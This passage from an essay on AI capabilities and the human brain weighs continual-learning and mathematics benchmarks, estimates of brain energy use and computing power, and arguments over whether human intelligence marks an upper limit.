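| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
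| Claude Opus 5, memory wiped after each round | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses that let a model run programs and keep files. Li and colleagues conclude that the best people outperform the best machines, which is true of the highest scores, but the comparison favours people. For each game, they picked the student with the best single round out of more than twenty, while a machine's figure averages the best rounds of its separate attempts. The best three students already score below the two leading systems, and the machines have higher averages throughout. A typical student probably did considerably worse than Opus 5.

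The last row shows that the machines really were learning. With its memory wiped, the same model did not improve at all.

People also changed their approach from round to round more than the machines did. After a bad round, the top three students set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the machines. After several failures in a game about forging gems, Opus 5 concluded that more valuable gems were impossible and kept repeating its existing recipes. When the characters and layouts changed between rounds but the rules did not, Opus 5 learned almost as fast as before, while Claude Sonnet 5 learned less than half as fast.

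The longest of these tests is *Continual Learning Exam*. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks from their own professions, each consisting of five linked assignments. One task is to maintain a chip design, and its fourth assignment reuses a list of fixes from the first. A system has to pass each assignment to see the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks, with one chance to revise each failed submission.

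These figures mostly reflect the scoring rather than a failure to learn. An assignment passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which has about 27 items on average, and a system that fails the second assignment is not given the remaining three, which also count as failures. Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments and between 66% and 85% of those it reached at each later stage, with no steady decline. The main results also lack a comparison with the same system starting afresh, which Asawa and colleagues included, so they show how hard the work is but not how much the systems learned from it.

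On this evidence, leading models can learn an unfamiliar set of rules over ten rounds about as well as a good student. Nobody has tested them over a period close to the length of a career. Opus 5's run through all 120 tasks took about 59 hours of working time, less than two weeks of a full-time job. The research on notes suggests that models' performance may get worse as experience accumulates. Experience does not always help people either. In a 2005 review of 62 comparisons among doctors, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai found 32 in which doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome measured.

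### Machines that do research

A model that learns nothing between tasks might still discover something new within one. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, because other people can check the result.

In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 68 unsolved problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a fixed budget for each attempt. It solved only two (3%), but most mathematicians would be pleased to solve one. The result is informative because the list was fixed, so the failures count as well as the successes.

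OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October, all from an unreleased model, is larger and harder to judge. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, provided the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the theorem is new and whether it matters, which takes much longer. We also can't infer how often the model failed from the number of manuscripts alone.

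Machines have more trouble with research that has no automatic check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results and rejected both. This is weak evidence about what machines can do now, because it covers only two cases and Anthropic has since replaced the model. Most human work in the field is also rejected, with NeurIPS, its main conference, turning down about three in four submissions. But the agents failed at the research rather than the programming, as Byrnes would expect.

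None of this is invention without examples, because all these models learned from a huge body of human work. Human mathematicians did too, so the fair comparison for a trained model is a trained mathematician, and by that standard machines have begun to make discoveries. But proving new theorems after such training is not the same as what humanity did when it had no mathematics to read.

### What language models may lack

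In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the problem lies in where language models start. In his view, brains are built from the beginning to model the world, guess what will happen and act accordingly. A mouse does all this with a brain a thousand times smaller than ours and no language. Children do it before they can speak, and language then makes them far more capable. Companies that scale up language models start instead with a simple mechanism for predicting text and hope that an understanding of the world will emerge.

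He thinks this explains why the models are so uneven. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on one of the hardest American high-school mathematics contests, but less than 75% on a contest for eight- to ten-year-olds. Other researchers reported in January 2025 that models that could name the colours of blocks in a picture struggled to judge whether the stack would fall.

Tenenbaum and his colleagues use a language model only to translate a description of a scene into a short program. In one example, someone describes a table with tall stacks of red blocks near the centre and a few short stacks at the edge, and asks which colour will mostly fall off if the table is bumped. The program sets up many possible versions of the scene, simulates the bump in each and counts the fallen blocks. Its answers come close to people's judgements, and it needs no training on falling blocks. A newer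 prototype writes a small model for each new situation, for example to judge how strong an athlete is from a few race results. It can add a factor nobody had planned for, such as a competitor who slept badly.

He acknowledges that in each field where these models predict people well, scientists wrote at least part of the code, which no one does for a child. He also says it is an open question whether the brain works this way, and that his approach is not nearly as far along as the industry's.

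His examples of failure come from models that are now old. More importantly, Astra wrote its own small simulations of the ARC-AGI-3 games and checked their predictions against the screen, much as his prototype does. A system built by scaling has therefore learned to build the kind of model he wants to start from. It needed vastly more data than a child to learn this, so his argument about efficiency still holds.

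Byrnes holds that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge naturally limits what they can do. Several people who think present methods will suffice replied that models now also learn by reinforcement learning from problems whose answers a program can check. A proof checker, a market or a physical experiment can reward a correct answer that no human has given. On continual learning, one respondent expects models to learn to manage their own memory the same way they learned to use other tools.

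Byrnes's counterexample is running a restaurant. He expects that people who favour current methods would collect emails and files from successful restaurants or build a simulated restaurant to train in. No human owner has ever needed this, and for some jobs the data do not exist. The two sides agree that a model built with current methods could learn the job if suitable training were available. They disagree about how often someone will have to arrange that training, and whether AI systems could soon arrange it themselves. The mathematics results favour the reply, but checking an answer in mathematics takes almost no time or effort, while a restaurant owner may have to wait a year to find out whether a decision was right.

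### What would count as inventing from scratch

Machines have already invented things without human examples in small, closed settings. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It rediscovered openings that people had developed over centuries and beat the strongest chess program of the day. But its designers had given it the rules and a definition of winning, which nobody has supplied for science.

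Byrnes says that a language model trained from a random start on data with no grammatical language would never produce any. That is surely true of a single model that learns by prediction. But Mordatch and Abbeel had already tried something closer to the Nicaraguan case in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017). They put small networks in a simulated world, gave them goals that required cooperation, and let them send one another symbols that had no meaning at first. The networks came to use particular symbols for particular places and actions, and combined them. Their code was tiny, like the world it described, and had nothing like the grammar of a sign language.

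A convincing demonstration would scale this up by placing many learners in a rich simulated world with no human text, recordings or designs, and rewarding them only for something basic such as survival. New learners would join over time and could learn only from those already there. The experiment would demonstrate invention if the learners' signals developed a grammar that let newcomers understand sentences they had never met, and if their tools kept improving beyond anything one learner could make alone.

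Two control groups would show whether the inventions came from the individual learner or the culture. In one, a single learner would get as much total experience as the whole population. In the other, each time a new generation arrived, the researchers would erase everything the population had built up. If only the population that kept its culture made progress, the result would match what human history shows about brains.

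An easier test would let a model learn from human culture but withhold the discovery it is meant to make. Researchers could train it only on text from before 1900, perhaps give it experimental results from later years, and see whether it arrives at relativity or quantum theory. They would have to ensure that no other later knowledge had reached it through modern editions or the wording of their questions. Success would show that a machine can do what Einstein did with the physics he inherited, but not that it can do what the first speakers of a language did.

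## Whether the human brain marks an upper limit

A brain like Einstein's runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of the roughly 100 watts a human body uses, though it makes up only 2% of the body's mass. The brain's existence shows that intelligence can reach at least the human level, but doesn't show whether it can go further. Some people suspect that hundreds of millions of years of selection have left little room for anything better, and the brain's low power consumption seems to support them.

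### What a childhood costs in energy

Over 18 years, a brain's energy use comes to

0.02 kilowatts × 24 hours × 365 days × 18 ≈ 3,200 kilowatt-hours,

which an average American household uses in less than four months. The true figure is somewhat higher, because a child's brain uses more energy than an adult's.

Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model of 2024, took 30.84 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. At that power, the chips alone would have used about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, roughly the energy 6,800 human brains use in 18 years. Training Grok 4 took about 13 times as much computation. At the same energy per operation, it would have used as much energy as about 90,000 brains use in 18 years.

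Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, counts the energy used by the whole body, since people also learn by moving and sensing. On that basis, a person uses as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion parameters, a small model by current standards. Training Llama took about as much energy as a thousand people use in 25 years.

These comparisons are uneven because a company trains a model once and can then run copies for millions of people, while every brain has to learn for itself. Llama's training energy would come to about 2 kilowatt-hours per person if divided among ten million users, enough to run a brain for four or five days. It is also unclear what to include, since these figures leave out both the evolution of the brain and the lives of everyone who wrote the model's training text. Leo Kozachkov, a neuroscientist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is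 Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, says that researchers still debate what to compare with what.

Once a model is trained, the brain's advantage can disappear. A person speaking 200 words a minute uses about 6 joules of brain energy per word. Olin-Ammentorp found that 12 language models in a public benchmark typically used less than that. But they achieved this only by answering many users at once, which is called batching. The energy per token for a batch of *b* users is roughly

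(*mb* + *k*)/*b*,

where *k* is the energy needed to fetch the model's parameters from memory and *m* is the extra energy for each user. If *k* were 50 joules and *m* were 1, a single user would cost 51 joules per token, while 50 users would cost 2 joules each. A brain manages its 6 joules per word with no one to share the cost, and it sees, hears and keeps its owner upright at the same time. On the other hand, a model that reasons at length may write thousands of words before it gives a short answer, so energy per word understates what an answer costs.

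Phones already run small language models on less than 20 watts, although the neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that no neural network could ever operate on that little power. If he meant a network as capable as a person, the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, shows that some hardware can do it. Matching the brain's efficiency may not matter much. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that a machine using a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, less than the minimum wage where he lives.

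### How much a brain computes

Carlsmith (2020) gives the best-known estimate of the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOPS would be enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software. He compares this to studying a steel bridge to work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job. You might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough without learning the minimum number needed.

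His main method starts by counting the signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so the synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second in total. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS. He thinks the computation needed for learning and for other signalling, such as slow chemical messages, probably fits within the same range.

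His other methods scale up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate, or use the brain's communication or energy as a guide.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOPS for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion (Moravec) | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, using networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, using a network that labels photographs | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
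| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy needed to erase information | at most about 7 × 10^21 |

The last row comes from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit always uses a minimum amount of energy. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. This would be a firm upper bound if every operation had to erase at least one bit, but in theory a machine can compute with very few erasures. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at under 10%.

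The main reason to suspect a higher figure is that a single neuron may do a lot of computing. When researchers trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, the network needed between five and eight layers. Modelling every neuron this way could raise the total to about 10^21 FLOPS, ten thousand times the top of Carlsmith's main range. But the researchers did not test how many biological neurons it would take to imitate an artificial one, which might also be many. Much of a neuron's complexity may also contribute nothing to thought. Byrnes notes that a physical model of a transistor can have 22 parameters, although a computer uses the transistor only as a switch.

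The figure could also be lower. Neurons are noisy, and many seem redundant, so a machine might not need to model each one. Carlsmith finds these reasons more persuasive than those for a higher figure, though he stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that experts disagree.

At 10^15 FLOPS, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 18 years. Training Grok 4 took almost 900 times as much, and about nine times as much even if brains run at 10^17 FLOPS. If Carlsmith's range is right, engineers already use more computation to train one model than a brain uses in its first 18 years. That amount would be enough to produce the human abilities that models still lack if it were used the way a brain uses it.

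### Whether one graphics card is enough

Byrnes draws a bolder conclusion. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave 75% odds that one high-end gaming computer of the time could run a human-level AI, once people had found the right algorithm and refined it for a few years. He took 10^14 FLOPS as a very conservative upper bound on the processing speed it would need, and a leading graphics card could reach 8.3 × 10^13. Later, in *Foom & Doom 1*, he guessed that one such card would also be enough to train the system from scratch.

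A commenter on the earlier post objected that graphics cards reach their top speed only when multiplying dense blocks of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, and most are inactive at any moment, so a card imitating the brain would spend most of its operations multiplying by zero and would need about 10^17 FLOPS. It would also have to fetch some 10^14 bytes a second from memory, a hundred times more than it can.

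Another commenter, a computer engineer, calculated the hardware needed by assuming a separate multiplication for every synapse. Byrnes replied that a program does not need a virtual neuron for every real one. If the brain represents an idea by a particular set of active cells, a program could give the idea a serial number instead. One short piece of code might replace a hundred neurons that work closely together. Such shortcuts would also weaken the first commenter's objection, but nobody knows the brain's algorithm well enough to say whether they exist.

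Memory raises a similar problem. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold between 59 and 590 terabytes, while the card in Byrnes's example has 24 gigabytes. About 2,500 cards would be needed to hold even the lower amount. Byrnes thinks that counting synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000, partly because one stored fact may need many synapses if the brain uses it in many calculations.

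His guess about training is harder to defend than his guess about running a finished system. A learner that needed the full 10^14 FLOPS would take about 22 years on that card to get through 18 years of experience. It could finish sooner only if it needed far less computation than his upper bound, or far less experience than a child.

The essayist who argued with Byrnes about driving thinks that training will take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer card can supply. He argues that known ways of learning from less data, such as simulating many possible futures or replaying old experience, use more computation for each real example. He is much less confident that running a trained system will take that much, since it can be smaller than the system that produced it. He is extrapolating from existing algorithms, whereas Byrnes expects a new kind. Carlsmith's estimate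 is also uncertain by much more than a factor of a thousand, so comparison with the brain cannot settle the disagreement.

### Why an evolved design need not be the best

Both sides of that dispute take the brain's performance as the target, but a machine may be able to do better. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg gave three reasons why people can sometimes expect to improve on something that evolved. They were writing about drugs and genetic changes for humans, but the reasons also apply to machines.

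One reason to doubt that the human brain marks an upper limit is that AI faces different trade-offs. Doubling the size of the brain might add another 20 watts to the body's needs, or about 400 kilocalories of food a day. That would have been a serious burden for a forager in a bad year, but the same energy from a power station costs about 5 cents a day. Birth also constrains the size of the brain, but not of a data centre. A human baby's head only just fits through its mother's pelvis, though anthropologists disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply limits growth in the womb.

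Bostrom and Sandberg's second reason is that natural selection favoured traits that helped organisms leave descendants, which are not always the traits we want. Isaac Newton had no children, so he was unsuccessful by that measure. People building a machine to prove theorems can design it for that purpose alone.

The third is that selection could not reach some designs. Nerve fibres in the brain often carry signals at about 10 metres a second, so a signal takes 15 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. An electrical signal in a cable covers about 3,000 kilometres in that time. No animal has evolved metal wiring, presumably because no series of small, useful changes leads to it. Carlsmith adds that the genome limits how much design information an animal can inherit, and that evolution can never start over.

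These differences matter even if no machine ever has better ideas than a person. A machine that thought exactly like a good engineer, but ten times faster, could do a decade's work in a year, and its owners could make a thousand copies of it. Brains also have advantages. A brain repairs itself and stores its memories where it uses them, while a computer spends much of its time and energy moving data between memory and processor. Bostrom and Sandberg's reasons show that there is probably room for improvement on the brain, but not how much.

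### What differences between people suggest

One explanation of why people differ in ability implies that the human brain's design could do better than even the ablest people. Copying errors keep introducing slightly harmful variants into the genome, and selection removes them slowly. Suppose that errors damage a fraction *u* of the copies of a gene in each generation, and that a damaged copy reduces its carrier's offspring by a fraction *s*. New errors and selection balance when the damaged share of copies is *u*/*s*.

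If *u* = 0.00001 and *s* = 0.001, which are invented but reasonable figures, 1% of gene copies are damaged at any time. If 10,000 genes affect the brain and everyone has one copy of each, the average person carries about 100 damaged genes, with a standard deviation of about 10. Someone with no damaged genes would be ten standard deviations from the average. The chance of being born that way is less than one in 10^43, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived. If the harm from each variant simply adds up, the human design could produce a person far more able than anyone in history. Real genetics is more complicated, and differences in ability also have other causes, including upbringing and common variants that do no harm overall.

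Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, disputes the argument that, because the brains of the least and most able people are almost identical, a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range should pass the top almost at once. She replies that the most able people may simply be better copies of the same design, with fewer harmful mutations. She compares them to working rocket cars in a yard where others have broken fuel tanks. A broken one may be fast after an afternoon's repair, but this does not help someone whose home-made car has only just started to move. Selection and mutation would produce a range of abilities however hard it was to improve the design, so that range is weak evidence of how difficult AI is.

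AI has approached or passed human performance slowly on some tasks and quickly on others. Chess programs played like good amateurs in the 1970s but did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. On ARC-AGI-3, the leading score rose from 0.5% to close to the median successful player's score in about six months.

### The case for a limit

Some parts of the nervous system have almost no room for improvement. A rod cell in the retina can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. In 1942, Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne found that people could see a flash when their rods absorbed only about 5 to 14 photons. Hair cells in the ear respond to movements smaller than the width of an atom. If selection has brought the senses this close to physical limits, it may have done the same for thought.

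But a limit on one component need not limit the whole system. Neither an eye nor a telescope can detect less than one photon, yet a telescope can detect much more distant objects because it collects more light. And no one has found a limit on reasoning comparable to the clear limit physics sets on detecting light.

The brain's energy use may be closer to a practical limit. If a brain uses a million times more energy per operation than the best possible computer would, the essay *Brain Efficiency* explains, hardware can still improve by about a factor of a million. If the brain is close to the limit, gains in hardware efficiency will soon run out. Chips are catching up with the brain in energy efficiency. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips in one survey fell short of the lower figure, though a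 few that use less precise numbers matched or exceeded it. Even if chips could never do better than this, a data centre with a million times a brain's power supply could still perform far more operations than a brain.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the idea that machines will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He expects diminishing returns to slow progress, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of 18.

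Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a fraction *p* of a process runs *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole runs faster by a factor of

1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*k*).

When *p* is 0.9, the factor cannot exceed 10, however large *k* becomes. Even if a machine could design a better chip in an afternoon, production would have to wait for a factory that takes two years to build.

These are good reasons to doubt an explosion of intelligence, but they do not show that the limit is at human level. Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may come close to human intelligence, and a process that speeds up tenfold and then stalls has still improved a great deal. Diminishing returns would make each step beyond human level harder than the last, but they would stop progress exactly at that level only by coincidence.

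Thorstad also argues that ability grows slowly even when computing power grows fast. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. The odds of winning at chess are one, though they don't show that intelligence in general grows the same way.

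### Whether people are general

All of this assumes that "human level" is a meaningful point on a scale. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, dispute that in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks our ancestors needed to survive, and that it seems general only because people cannot see what they are missing. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, though ordinary computers can easily beat him. They infer that people in general are bad at chess.

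Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no one has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

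The reply is true, but it applies equally to machines. There are 2^1,048,576 possible rules that give a yes or no answer to a list of 20 yes-or-no facts. Most of them follow no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise about a million separate answers. With a few hundred facts, no computer in the universe could store a typical rule. Chess is better evidence of human limits, because its rules are short and people are still far from the best possible play.

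Goldfeder and colleagues would rather measure how quickly a system learns new tasks that matter, including tasks that people can't do. This avoids one problem with "human level" as a measure. A machine can be far above human level at chess, near it at an unfamiliar game and far below it at peeling an egg, so an average of the three would mean very little. But comparing machines with people is still useful on particular tasks, especially when the question is whether a machine can do someone's job.

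### Beating the best people at one task

On some tasks, machines are already well beyond the best people:

- **Chess.** Carlsen's rating peaked at 2,882, and the best programs have ratings above 3,600. A gap that large means that he could expect fewer than two points from 100 games. The figure is approximate, because programs earn their ratings mainly against one another.
- **Go.** DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. A later version won 60 online games out of 60 against leading professionals.
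- **Drone racing.** In 2023, an autonomous drone called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its fastest time was half a second better than the best human time.

Each case shows that human ability is not the upper limit for that task, including a physical task that depends on reactions and control. But the machines did not surpass people in every aspect of these tasks. Swift had trained for one course and could not recover from a crash, which human pilots can sometimes do. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program that normally beats professionals. He used a strategy that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses, and a human opponent would probably have recognised it.

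To surpass people overall, a system would have to match the best specialists in science, business, manual work and everything else people do, and handle jobs that mix these skills or that nobody has described in advance. Current systems are far from this. The best model completed only 12% of the long professional tasks in GDPx.

Machines have passed people on single tasks, but there could still be a limit on overall ability. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, with fixed resources, a system that specialises in a few tasks will usually outperform one that handles many. This trade-off affects people severely because a brain has to divide its 20 watts and limited volume among everything a person does. A data centre can hold thousands of specialised programs and add more without making the others worse. It would still need a way to choose between them, combine their work and detect when none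 of them is suitable. People do this better than machines in many jobs, but nothing known about the brain suggests that they do it as well as possible.
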